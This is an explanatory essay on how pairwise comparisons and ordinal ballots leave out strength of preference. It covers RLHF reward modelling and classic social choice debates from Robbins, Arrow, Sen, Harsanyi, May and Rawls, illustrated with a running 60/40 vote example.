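# Strength of preference in pairwise comparisons and ordinal voting

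## What a preference comparison records and what it leaves out

A pairwise comparison is a judgement about which of two options a person prefers. A referendum collects one such judgement from each voter, a ranked ballot contains one for every pair of candidates, and AI companies pay people to compare pairs of chatbot answers. In each case the record shows which option the person preferred, but not how strongly.

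Leaving out strength of preference can change which option wins. Suppose 100 people must choose between A and B. Sixty prefer A and would each be better off by 1 unit if A won. Forty prefer B and would each be better off by 3 units if B won. A wins a majority vote by 60 to 40, but B produces the larger total gain, 120 units to 60. In this electorate, majority voting and adding up gains give different results whenever the minority's average gain is more than 1.5 times the majority's. The vote count can't show whether that is the case, because it would be 60 to 40 whatever the size of the gains.

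Voting theorists and philosophers of democracy have long argued over how to interpret votes that don't record strength of preference. AI researchers have now joined them, because they train models on the same kind of data.

### Ordinal and cardinal data

Rankings and pairwise choices are ordinal data, which give only the order of the options. In cardinal data, such as sums of money, the sizes of the differences are also meaningful. The gains of 1 and 3 in the example are cardinal, but voters can't record them on an ordinary ballot.

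Preference intensity, or strength of preference, is how much more a person wants one option than another. It differs from stakes, which are how much a decision affects a person's life or interests, whether or not she feels strongly about it. A tenant may care little about a planning decision that will force her out of her home. Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, illustrate intensity with a group choosing dinner. Alice ranks pizza above steak above burger, but only mildly prefers the pizza. Bob submits the same ranking, but he is a vegetarian and can eat only the pizza. Their identical ballots don't show that his preference for pizza is stronger.

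An option's average utility is the mean of how good it is for each person affected. If each person's less preferred option counts as zero, A has an average utility of 0.6 in the 60/40 case and B has 1.2. Average utility is the utilitarian standard, and it ignores how the good is distributed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but anyone who cares about equality would choose the first.

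With two options, majority rule picks the one that more people prefer. The Borda rule also works on longer rankings. With m options, each ballot gives m − 1 points to the top option, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to zero, and the option with the most points wins. An option therefore earns one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. With two options the two rules agree, so Borda also picks A, by 60 points to 40.

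The gap in Borda points between two options depends only on how many other options the voter ranks between them. It can look like a measure of strength on a longer ballot, where an option three places above another earns three more points. Alice and Bob each give pizza two points and steak one. If a fourth dish is added and both rank it between pizza and steak, the gap grows to two points for both, although neither feels differently about either meal.

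### How comparisons train an AI model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main method for training on comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. They showed people two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. In some tasks people found it easier to compare clips than to give them numerical scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted.

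Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers use pairwise comparisons to train language models. They start with a model that can already follow instructions. It produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person chooses one. The developers collect many such choices and use them to fit a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

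The fitting step needs an assumption about how values produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta(u(x)-u(y)))}$$

Here u(x) and u(y) are the values of the two responses, and the inverse temperature β sets how reliably the better one wins for a given difference in value. At β = 1, a response that is better by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that is better by 3 wins about 95%. At β = 5, the figures are 99.3% and almost exactly 100%, so a small improvement and a large one produce nearly the same record. This function is a link function, meaning that it turns a difference in value into a probability of choice.

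To fit the reward model, developers use the formula in reverse, starting from the known choices to find the values. They normally drop β and let the scores absorb its scale. For each pair, the training program uses the current scores to calculate the probability of the person's choice, then adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. The program then adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty. Only differences between scores matter, as Lambert notes, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. When people disagree with each other, the fitted scores are a compromise. Halpern and colleagues explain that these scores rank the responses exactly as the Borda rule would if there is unlimited data and each response's score can be set independently.

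In principle, the formula can recover the size of a difference from how often people choose one response over another, but this requires many answers about the same pair. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically hold only one answer per pair. A single answer cannot show whether people would choose the winner 55% or 99% of the time.

Developers have practical reasons not to collect repeated judgments of the same pair. Human preference data can cost a developer hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, by Lambert's account. A language model can produce unlimited new responses, so a developer who pays for a second opinion on an old pair has less to spend on new ones. Meta asked annotators for a simple choice between two responses mainly to collect more diverse prompts, according to its report on its model *Llama 2* (2023). Comparisons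 also become less useful as training proceeds, because they help most when the responses come from a recent version of the model. The reward model makes up for the missing repetitions by generalising from one pair to similar pairs, so the probability it assigns to any particular pair is mostly an extrapolation.

Some developers ask how strong a preference is, then discard the answer. Lambert describes five-point and eight-point scales that run from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Anthropic's crowdworkers used such a scale for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), but the researchers left out comparisons at the weakest level and treated all the rest as binary and of equal weight. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) says that developers often reduce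 a batch of rankings to pairs of one chosen and one rejected response, without the size of the difference, because such pairs are easy to optimise. Many also combine several people's labels into a majority vote before fitting a model, according to Halpern and colleagues. A 60/40 split is then recorded the same way as a unanimous verdict.

In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer training process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. AI models now make some of the comparisons that people used to make, but the developers of the latest models have not published the proportion. When an AI judge only picks a winner, its comparison also leaves out the strength of the preference.

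### Within one person and between persons

A comparison loses information of two kinds, and a remedy for one can leave the other untouched.

A preference comparison does not record which of a person's own preferences matters most to her. Whitfill and Slocum imagine a choice between two AI models on three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, which is worth 100. The other improves the style of the remaining two answers, which is worth 0.2 each. A count of wins favours the second model two to one, even though the first model's improvement is worth far more. The example assumes a single set of preferences, the developer's, so disagreement between people does not explain the wrong result. Voters have the same problem when they cast one vote on each of several issues and cannot show which issue they care about most.

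Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that perfect data would not help. In one of their examples a model has three strategies for answering three questions, cannot tell the questions apart, and so must use one strategy for all of them. A judge who never errs compares every pair of answers. With illustrative numbers put in, the case looks like this:

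| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on question 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Strategy C never gives the best answer to any question but is easily the best policy overall, yet the Borda rule picks A. If every 0.9 were changed to 0.1, all the comparisons would stay the same, but C would be the worst of the three. More comparisons from the judge, however many, would not distinguish the two situations.

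Pairwise comparisons don't record whether one person cares more than another, which is the information lost in the 60/40 case and in the case of Alice and Bob. Halpern and colleagues give a starker example, in which each person supplies only one comparison. A population where everybody is indifferent then produces the same 50/50 split as one divided evenly between strong opposing preferences.

Better information about each person does not by itself solve this problem. Even if everyone in the 60/40 case reported her gain honestly on a scale of her own, the scales might have different units. If we measure the forty's gains in units three times as large, every 3 becomes a 1, and the totals become 60 for A and 40 for B. Everything the forty reported about their own preferences is still true, because the order of each person's options and the proportions between her gains have not changed. To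 add gains across people, someone has to make an interpersonal comparison, which is a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. The medical example needs no such judgement, because all the improvements there matter to the same person.

Both losses occur together in RLHF. Different people label different prompts, and the reward model pools their answers into one score for each response. A stylistic preference that many annotators hold mildly may outweigh a safety concern, either because each annotator's labels count equally across prompts or because few annotators care about safety. The pooled data do not show which reason applies.

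### What "neutral" could mean

Majority rule treats all voters alike and all options alike. If two voters exchange ballots, the result stays the same, a property voting theorists call anonymity. If A and B trade places on every ballot, they also trade places in the result, which they call neutrality. The 60/40 vote has both properties, but so does adding up the gains, because the total doesn't depend on whose gains they are or what the options are called. Equal treatment in this sense is therefore no reason to prefer one method to the other.

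Even if strong preferences are as common in the majority as in the minority, ignoring them can lower expected average utility, because the differences only partly cancel out over many votes. Suppose two votes are each split 60 to 40. In the first, each member of the majority gains 1 if their side wins, and each member of the minority gains 3 if theirs does. In the second, these gains are swapped. Majority rule delivers total gains of 60 and 180, an average of 120. Always siding with the minority would deliver 120 and 40, an average of 80, so someone who sees only the ballots does best to follow the majority. Someone who could also see the gains would choose the minority's option in the first vote and the majority's in the second, for an average of 150. Majority rule therefore delivers a fifth less than the best possible average. It loses nothing only if the minority's total gain never exceeds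 the majority's. Theorists measure how large the shortfall can get by a rule's distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the rule delivers.

In a third sense, the omission is neutral if it harms no identifiable group. This can differ from neutrality in average utility. If each of the sixty gains 2 from A and each of the forty gains 3 from B, the totals are equal at 120, so choosing A does not lower average utility. But if the forty are always the same people, such as speakers of a minority language, they each forgo 3 units in vote after vote, although a rule that counted strength would have no reason to prefer A every time. If the gains are instead 1 and 3, as before, and the forty are drawn by lot before each vote, majority rule lowers average utility but harms no particular group.

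There are four competing views on the 60/40 case. Sceptics about interpersonal comparison say the 1 and the 3 do not belong on one scale, because nothing establishes that one person's gain is larger than another's. Defenders of political equality say A should win even if the figures are right, because each person is entitled to an equal vote however strongly she feels. Utilitarians and others who think strength must count say the forty's larger gains are a reason to choose B, and strict utilitarians consider that reason decisive. Some defenders of comparison data say the data already contain information about strength, because people choose more consistently when the difference matters more to them.

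## The view that strength of preference cannot be compared between people

Sceptics about interpersonal comparison reject the 60/40 example because it compares gains of 1 and 3 between different people. If they are right, an ordinary ballot leaves out nothing that the people counting it could have used. Economists developed this position between the 1930s and the 1950s, and much of voting theory still starts from it.

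### Why Robbins thought the comparison had no test

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, the British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) attacked an argument for redistribution. Many English economists of his time reasoned that the more income a person has, the less she values another pound. They inferred that a rich man values a pound less than a poor man does, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction as long as it does little harm to production. Robbins rejected the inference from how one person values money at different incomes to a comparison between two people.

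Robbins asked how two observers could settle a disagreement. If they disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at given prices, they can ask A, or offer her the choice and watch. If they disagree about how A's satisfaction from an income of £1,000 compares with B's from an income of £2,000, asking doesn't help, because A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction, and neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins added that testing their blood wouldn't measure their satisfaction.

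Robbins admitted that people make such comparisons every day, but he denied that science could support them. In the preface to his revised edition, he wrote that they involve "judgments of value rather than judgments of fact". A legislator may therefore decide that the forty's gains outweigh the sixty's, but she is taking a moral position that no scientific finding supports. Robbins thought that even a proven rise in total satisfaction would not show that anyone ought to bring it about. He did not expect much to change in practice. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, he called the practical implications of his differences with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender".

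### How Arrow's independence condition shuts out strength

The American economist Kenneth Arrow went further than Robbins, writing that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning" (quoted in List, *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, 2002). In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), he therefore worked only with orderings. He asked whether any rule could combine everybody's ordering of the options into a single group ordering while meeting a short list of conditions.

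One of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the group's choice from a set of options depend only on how people order the options in that set. Arrow defended it with the example of an election in which a candidate dies after voters have submitted their rankings. He argued that officials should cross out the dead candidate's name and count what remains, because otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day.

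Rules that award points for rank fail this test. In Arrow's example, two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. With 4 points for first place, 3 for second, and so on, x wins with 10 points to z's 8. All three voters prefer x to y, so removing y should not affect x's victory. But when the points are recalculated without y, x and z tie.

A rule that meets the condition cannot respond to strength of preference when choosing between A and B. If the gains in the original 60/40 vote are swapped, so that each of the sixty gains 3 and each of the forty gains 1, every voter still ranks A and B the same way, and the condition requires the same winner. A rule that chose B in the original vote because the forty gain so much would therefore have to choose B after the swap too, when the total gains are 180 for A and 40 for B.

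A voter might reveal something about how strongly they prefer A to B by ranking many other options between them. The condition also rules out this evidence, because it requires the group's preference between A and B to depend only on how each voter ranks those two. As Nitzan and Nitzan point out in *Balancing Democracy*, this excludes both how strongly people feel about the two options and how they compare them with others. The economist Eric Maskin has proposed a weaker condition that lets the number of options in between count.

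Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, separates two requirements that Arrow's condition combines. The first is that the choice between A and B may depend only on how good A and B are for each person. The second is that the rule may use only each person's ranking of the options. Adding up gains meets only the first requirement, and the Borda rule meets only the second. Strength of preference is excluded completely only when both requirements apply.

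Arrow based independence on what he called a value judgement, not on logic. He imagined a group that has divided its bread and wine fairly, with more wine and less bread for the wine-lovers. Then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow thought the wine-lovers should not now get more than an equal share of the bread, because tastes for things nobody can have should not affect the division of what is left. He spoke only for himself in this.

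Majority rule meets the independence condition, but its results can go in a circle when there are three or more options. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Arrow proved that if people may order three or more options in any way, every rule that meets his conditions and always produces a consistent ordering either lets one person's preferences prevail every time or fixes some choices in advance, whatever people want. He attributed this to excluding interpersonal comparisons. The theorem doesn't apply to the 60/40 vote, which has only two options, so a sceptic can use majority rule there without contradiction.

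### A scale for one person

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to get more than an ordering from one person's choices. Suppose she prefers A to B and B to C. Offer her a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Raise or lower p until she no longer minds which she gets. If her preferences between lotteries are consistent in certain ways, numbers exist for which

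$$u(B) = p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(C)$$

If we set her value for A at 1 and for C at 0, her value for B is p. If she is indifferent when p is 0.9, for example, B is nine-tenths of the way up from C to A. This is a cardinal scale, so unlike a ranked ballot, it shows whether B is a close second or a distant one in her own preferences.

However, we chose the values 1 and 0 ourselves. We could multiply all her numbers by any positive number and add any constant, and they would still match every choice she makes, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The lotteries fix only the ratios of the differences between her numbers. The method therefore measures the relative strength of each person's own preferences, but still provides no way to compare strength between people.

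Scales built from choices between gambles may not measure strength of preference even within one person. Gerasimou (2020), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, repeats a long-standing criticism that these scales mix strength of preference with attitudes to risk. Someone who chooses B for certain over an 80% chance of A may think B is nearly as good as A, or she may just dislike gambling.

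### How the list of options decides who counts as mild

An obvious fix is to give everyone the same range, with each person's best option at 1 and worst at 0, and then add the numbers. With two options, this gives every preference a strength of 1. If 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, A gets 60 and B gets 40, so adding utilities is the same as majority rule.

Now suppose A is a swimming pool, B is a library, and a third proposal, C, would put a waste incinerator near the homes of the sixty. Compared with the incinerator, the pool and the library seem almost equally good to the sixty, who value A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0. The forty live far away and want only the library, so their values are 0, 1 and 0. The library now wins with 94 points (54 from the sixty and 40 from the forty) against 60 for the pool.

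If the third proposal is instead D, a hospital near the homes of the forty, the result is reversed. D is worth ten times as much as the library to the forty, and nothing to the sixty.

| Options on the list | Values for each of the sixty | Values for each of the forty | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | A 60, B 40 |
| A, B, C | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | A 60, B 94, C 0 |
| A, B, D | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.1, 1 | A 60, B 4, D 40 |

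Nobody changes their mind about the pool or the library. With the incinerator on the list, the sixty's preference for the pool counts for 0.1 and the forty's preference for the library counts for 1. With the hospital on the list instead, the sixty's preference counts for 1 and the forty's for 0.1. The incinerator scores zero and cannot win, but including it affects whose preferences count as mild, and therefore whether the pool or the library wins. Whoever draws up the list can use this to influence the result. Vote budgets, which give every voter the same number of credits to spread over several issues, are another form of scaling.

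Baccelli notes that this rule, known as relative utilitarianism, breaks the pair requirement because each person's score depends on her best and worst options, even when the choice is between two others. According to List, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that the 0-to-1 range is correct if utility means only the satisfaction of preferences, since each person's top option fully satisfies her preferences. But Hausman also thought that utility in this sense was not what utilitarian economists need for moral purposes. The rule would give a person whose best option is a slightly nicer lunch as much weight as one whose best option is surgery.

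### Sen's replies

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen asked what information each rule needs. He let rules use utility numbers instead of orderings, then specified which changes to the numbers should not affect the result. If each person's zero and unit can change separately, we cannot compare gains between people. If the zeros can change separately but everyone shares a unit, we can add gains. A case for B in the 60/40 vote requires only a shared unit, because we would need to know that the forty gain more, but not whether they are happier or unhappier than the sixty to begin with. A rule that helps whoever is worst off requires comparing how well off people are, but it doesn't need a common unit for gains.

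Sen also proved that giving each person a cardinal scale does not avoid Arrow's result if the scales remain separate and the pair requirement applies. Changing a person's unit can turn a gain of 1 into a gain of 3, so the size of her gain between A and B is informative only relative to her other gains. Under the pair requirement, the rule cannot use those other gains when it ranks A and B.

Sen's most useful reply to the sceptic is that comparison can be partial. His example was the emperor Nero playing music while Rome burned. We can conclude that the Romans were worse off in total without knowing the exact rate of exchange between Nero's pleasure and everyone else's suffering, as long as we can rule out the absurdly high rates at which his pleasure would outweigh their suffering.

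The same reasoning works for the 60/40 vote. Let r be the gain to each of the forty divided by the gain to each of the sixty, so that B has the larger total when r is above 1.5. Someone who is confident that r is between 2 and 5 can choose B without knowing its exact value, and someone who thinks it is between 0.5 and 1.2 can choose A. Someone whose range is 1 to 3 can't tell which total is larger. If she can't rule out any positive value of r, she can rank one option above another only when nobody prefers the lower one. Robbins's arguments are strongest against a claim to know r exactly, but few decisions require that.

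Theorists disagree about which of Arrow's restrictions to drop. Blackorby and Bossert argue that the most promising escape is to use richer information about well-being, including comparisons between people. Fleurbaey and Hammond, in a survey that Baccelli cites, thought it might be better to give up independence and treat comparisons between people as welcome but not essential. Baccelli argues that the two approaches overlap. The Borda rule compares how many options each person ranks below a given one, and relative utilitarianism compares where an option falls between each person's worst and best options. A sceptic who accepts either rule has therefore accepted a comparison between people, although neither quantity necessarily matches how much each person gains.

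### Harsanyi's theorem and comparison by empathy

John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), thought that adding utilities followed from modest assumptions. Suppose each person's choices between lotteries fit a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, and so do the choices made on behalf of the group. Suppose also that whenever every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

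$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x) + c$$

The indifference assumption means that the group's utility depends only on the individual utilities. For each person and for the group, the utility of a fifty-fifty lottery between two options is the average of the two options' utilities. So the function that turns individual utilities into the group's must turn averages into averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that. If the group must also prefer whatever some people prefer and nobody opposes, all the weights are positive.

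Harsanyi's theorem gives a powerful argument for adding people's numbers, but it does not supply the weights, so someone still has to choose them. If we divide one person's numbers by 3 and multiply her weight by 3, W stays the same. If everyone in the 60/40 vote is on a 0-to-1 scale and the members of each group have equal weight, B beats A when each of the forty has more than 1.5 times the weight of each of the sixty, which is the same threshold as for r.

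Harsanyi thought people could compare strength of preference by empathy. An observer imagines being in another person's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing, and estimates how much she would gain. His example, which Gerasimou quotes, is someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wants to know "which friend of mine would enjoy the concert most". Harsanyi assumed that the same psychological laws hold for everyone, so an observer can study what causes differences in satisfaction. If two people behave alike in all observable ways, he argued, we have no reason to suppose a hidden difference between them.

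Robbins could answer that this last step is also a convention, since no observation could refute it. He would be right, but rejecting the step would also prevent us from saying that two people with the same broken leg are in similar pain. Harsanyi's account is weaker when people differ greatly. The forty and the sixty want different things, and observers who imagine themselves in each position may arrive at different ratios. Decades later, Arrow raised his own objection by asking, "What are those objects we are adding up?"

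List distinguishes whether evidence alone can settle interpersonal comparisons from whether such comparisons are possible, two questions that sceptics often conflate. He agrees with Robbins that evidence alone can't settle them, and he compares the problem with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that several incompatible translations can fit everything a speaker says and does, yet people still translate, because long-standing conventions pick out one scheme. Similarly, a fixed link between utility and some observable sign would allow comparisons. The link needs a defence, and people who choose different signs may reach different verdicts on the 60/40 vote.

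### Ranking improvements without measuring them

Gerasimou asks what can be done without cardinal numbers. Each person ranks her possible improvements by answering questions such as whether she prefers a to b more than she prefers c to d. The planner then compares where the same improvement falls in different people's rankings.

In his example, three football fans are to receive one World Cup ticket each. The first fan values the three tickets at $2,000, $1,500 and $800, and the second values the same tickets at $100, $40 and $20. The third fan likes the last of these best, so the top ticket must go to one of the other two. Adding up valuations would give it to the first fan, who would pay $500 more for it than for the middle ticket, while the second would pay only $60 more. Gerasimou's criterion gives it to the second fan, because his step from the middle ticket to the top one is larger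 than his step from the bottom ticket to the middle one ($60 against $20), whereas the first fan's is smaller ($500 against $700). Under this criterion, a rich fan therefore doesn't get the top ticket just because his dollar amounts are larger.

Gerasimou acknowledges that his method has limits. With three people and three items, some allocation always passes his test, but with more, the comparisons can form a cycle. People may also gain by misreporting their rankings of improvements under the allocation procedure he proposes. A more basic difficulty for the present dispute is that when A and B are the only options, each person has just one improvement to rank, so the ranking contains no information about strength. If the incinerator is added, the step from library to pool becomes the smallest improvement for the sixty, while the step from pool to library ties for the largest among the forty.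 The forty then appear to care more, as they did on the 0-to-1 scale, and for the same reason. Asking for less precise information avoids false precision, but comparing people still depends on an assumption about which positions in their rankings are equivalent.

### From "hard to measure" to "treat as equal"

The sceptic's premise doesn't show that each preference should count the same, though people often draw that conclusion from it. If nobody can establish that the forty gain three times as much as the sixty, nobody can establish that they gain the same amount either, because that is also a comparison between people.

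Robbins wrote that, for purposes of public finance, Western democracies agree to assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. But if someone from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower caste, Robbins argued, we could not refute him. We could call his valuation hateful and defend our own as convenient or morally right, but not as a scientific result. By Robbins's argument, neither equal nor unequal weights have factual support.

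We cannot defend the inference by saying that we have no idea who gains more and should therefore expect the gains to be equal. This assumes that there is a common quantity to be ignorant about, which a strict sceptic denies. The argument also gives no definite answer. Suppose one of the forty is equally likely to gain three times as much as one of the sixty or a third as much. If the unit is the gain of one of the sixty, the expected gain of one of the forty is the average of 3 and 1/3, or about 1.67, and B wins by roughly 67 to 60. If the unit is the gain of one of the forty, each of the sixty has an expected gain of about 1.67, and A wins by 100 to 40. The answer depends on the unit even though the uncertainty is symmetrical, and the expected gains are equal only if we choose a unit that makes them so.

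A consistent sceptic can say that A is better for sixty people and B is better for forty, but she can say nothing more about their gains. She may still want A to win, though her reason must be something other than how much anyone gains, such as each voter's right to an equal say.

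## The view that every vote should count equally, however strongly it is felt

Defenders of political equality can accept that strength of preference can be measured and compared between people, which the sceptics deny. Even if a perfect instrument showed that each of the library's forty supporters would gain three times as much as each of the pool's sixty, these defenders would still build the pool. They see a vote as a citizen's equal share of authority over a common decision, so they think how much she would benefit should not affect how much her vote counts.

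### What May's theorem proves

The American mathematician Kenneth May proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952) that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result, which may be a tie, for every possible set of votes. It must treat all voters equally (anonymity) and both options equally (neutrality). It must also respond positively to votes, meaning that if A is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards A, for instance from B to abstention, A must win.

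The 60/40 vote shows why majority rule is the only rule left. Suppose 40 people vote for A, 40 vote for B and 20 abstain. If A won, neutrality would require B to win once all the voters changed sides. But there would still be 40 votes for each option, and by anonymity it doesn't matter who cast them, so A would have to win again. Only a tie avoids the contradiction. Now let the 20 abstainers vote for A one at a time. The first breaks the tie in A's favour and the rest keep A ahead, so A must win at 60 to 40. The same steps work for any numbers.

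Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, points out that some other familiar rules violate these conditions. Shareholders' meetings give some people more votes than others, which violates anonymity. A two-thirds requirement favours the existing arrangement, which violates neutrality. A tie-break also violates one of the conditions, because a chair's casting vote gives one person more power and a rule that keeps the status quo favours one option.

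May's method leaves out strength of preference before any of these conditions apply. As Hansen (2009) shows in a summary of May's article, May recorded each voter as 1 for preferring one option, −1 for preferring the other, or 0 for indifference.

Suppose instead that voters could report the size of their gains. Adding up the gains would still meet the conditions, and B would win. Adding up the cube roots of the gains would also meet them, but each of the forty would contribute only 1.44, and A would win by 60 to about 58. More than one rule would therefore meet the conditions. Majority rule would fail the responsiveness condition, because a tied vote stays tied when one voter comes to care more.

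May's theorem shows that majority rule treats all voters alike and all options alike. It doesn't show that majority rule maximises average utility or that its losses fall evenly across groups. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue against weighting votes by strength of preference needs a separate reason for recording only which option each person prefers.

### Equal votes and equal standing

One reason to count votes equally is that an equal vote gives each citizen a standing that doesn't depend on what she wants. In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) argued that equal political rights are valuable for more than the laws they produce. He held that an equal voice in deciding basic social conditions strengthens people's sense of their own worth and requires them to moderate their claims to what everyone can recognise as just.

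Rawls thought "one person, one vote" could have exceptions. He thought that anyone who proposes unequal political rights must justify them to the people who would get less, by showing that the inequality makes those people's other liberties more secure. His example was John Stuart Mill's proposal to give extra votes to better-educated citizens. Rawls allowed that Mill's scheme might be perfectly just if government were like a ship, where passengers let the captain steer because he knows more about sailing and wants to arrive safely as much as they do.

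Weighting votes by strength of preference is hard to justify in this way to the sixty voters who care less about the decision. Each of their votes would count for a third as much as a neighbour's, and the reason would be a larger total gain that goes entirely to other people. That reason does not show that their own liberties would be more secure.

A utilitarian can answer that nobody has a lower standing, because the same scale applies to everyone. Any one of the sixty would have more weight in another vote where she cared more. This answer is good if different people feel strongly about different issues, but less convincing if some people feel strongly about nearly everything, since they would permanently have more say than calmer people.

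### Desires, beliefs and questions of justice

Rawls considered the complaint that majority rule ignores the intensity of desire, and replied that intensity is irrelevant to questions of justice. Suppose ninety people in a town each favour a ban on a minority's religious services with strength 2, and the ten worshippers each oppose it with strength 10. Adding up the strengths favours the ban by 180 to 100. Rawls thought that freedom of conscience should stand however deeply people feel against it. Legislators may have to take public anger into account when judging what is feasible, but the anger does not affect what is right.

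Majority rule would also ban the services, by 90 votes to 10. Rawls denied that a law is just because a majority wants it, and he defended majority rule only as the best available way of getting just and effective laws. His argument removes a reason for weighting votes by strength of preference, but it doesn't make the unweighted result right.

To explain why conviction should not give a vote more weight, Rawls described an ideal legislature whose members are impartial and vote only on which law is most just. They are giving opinions, rather like a panel of experts, whereas buyers in a market can express strength of preference by spending more on what they want more. Rawls saw no reason to give a confident opinion more weight, because he doubted that confident people are more likely to be right.

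That doubt concerns a fact about people and could be mistaken. Suppose one legislator is right 90% of the time, three others are each right 60% of the time, and all four judge independently. If the three disagree with her and the two options were equally likely to be right beforehand, the odds are still 9 to about 3.4 that she is right. Giving her opinion extra weight would improve the result, but the legislature would have to know her record. It could use her confidence instead only if confident people were more accurate.

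The political philosopher Peter Jones, in *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988), distinguished wants from beliefs. Two people may oppose a policy equally strongly, one because she would dislike living with it and the other because he believes it will fail or is wrong. Jones thought that intensity should ideally influence decisions about wants, but he questioned its relevance to beliefs. Pressure groups, vote trading and point voting all give intensity some influence without distinguishing wants from beliefs, and Jones considered how far this counts against them.

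Suppose the forty oppose the pool because they are convinced it will bankrupt the town. Their strength of feeling then reflects a belief about money, and an audit would be a better response than extra votes. If they instead want a library they would use every day, Jones's argument gives no reason to ignore how much they want it.

Rawls's argument is also weaker in that case. He accepted that justice sometimes allows a range of choices, such as how much a society should save. He thought the majority's decision settles the matter within that range if conscientious legislators could reasonably favour it. The choice between a pool and a library is probably of this kind. A defender of equal votes would then have to rely mainly on equal standing, because neither option is unjust.

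### Fanaticism and expensive tastes

If strong feelings carried more weight, campaigners would have a reason to inflame them. Suppose everyone in the 60/40 vote initially stands to gain 1 from getting their choice, so the pool leads 60 to 40. Campaigners then persuade twenty of the library's supporters that the pool is an insult to their way of life, and those twenty come to care three times as much. The library's total rises to 80 and it wins, although neither building has changed.

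The American political scientist Ian Shapiro raises a similar worry about public deliberation in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*. He argues that people with intense preferences and abundant resources can easily hijack institutions meant to encourage deliberation and use them to bargain for the outcomes they want. His argument is about deliberation rather than weighted voting, but if he is right, equal votes alone don't prevent groups with intense preferences from gaining extra influence, because much of the bargaining happens before anyone votes.

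Expensive tastes raise a problem of fairness even if nobody encourages them. Suppose one pensioner at a community centre is happy with a cup of tea and another is miserable without vintage wine. If the centre spends its money according to strength of preference, the tea drinker gets less because she has learned to be content with little. One reply is that adults share responsibility for their tastes and should adjust them to what they can fairly expect.

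The objection about expensive tastes has little force when people could not have avoided the preference. A wheelchair user who wants a ramp has not cultivated an expensive taste, and neither has a child who wants lessons in the only language she speaks. A rule that ignores strength of preference treats these wants the same way as a cultivated taste for wine.

### Why felt strength can mislead about stakes

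A ramp matters because of what a person can't do without it, even if she has stopped asking for one. T. M. Scanlon's *Preference and urgency* (1975) distinguishes two ways of comparing people's claims. A subjective standard relies only on the preferences of the people affected, while an objective standard uses something else, such as health or nutrition. Scanlon argued that subjective standards often conflict with our intuitions about which claims are urgent. In his example, a man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but his claim to help with the monument isn't necessarily as strong as his claim to help with getting enough to eat would be.

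People can also have a great deal at stake yet feel only a mild preference. Constant frustration is hard to bear, so people who cannot improve their situation often come to want less. Samuel Stouffer's research on American soldiers, published in 1949, found that soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the services where they had a better chance of it. Perhaps the soldiers with poor prospects had stopped hoping for promotion, or perhaps good prospects had raised the others' expectations too high. Either way, soldiers' frustration was a poor guide to how bad their prospects were.

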